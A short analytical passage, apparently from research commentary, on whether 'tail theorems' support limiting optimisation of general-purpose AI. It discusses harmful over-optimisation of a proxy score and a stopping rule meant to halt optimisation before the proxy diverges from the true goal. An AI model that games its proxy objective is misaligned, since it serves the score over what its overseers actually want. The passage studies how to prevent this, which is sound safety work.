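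Maier and colleagues use the tail theorems to argue for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. They think harmful over-optimisation is plausibly the default, because the conditions for a good result are narrow and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems don't show how often those conditions hold, so they can't establish the default. The case for a limit is stronger if the attributes share a budget, because enough optimisation will then deplete the ignored ones whatever the tails are. The breaking point can also sometimes be located. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule gives a safe point to anyone who can put an upper limit on the angle between the score and the true goal, though nobody may know that angle for a general-purpose system.
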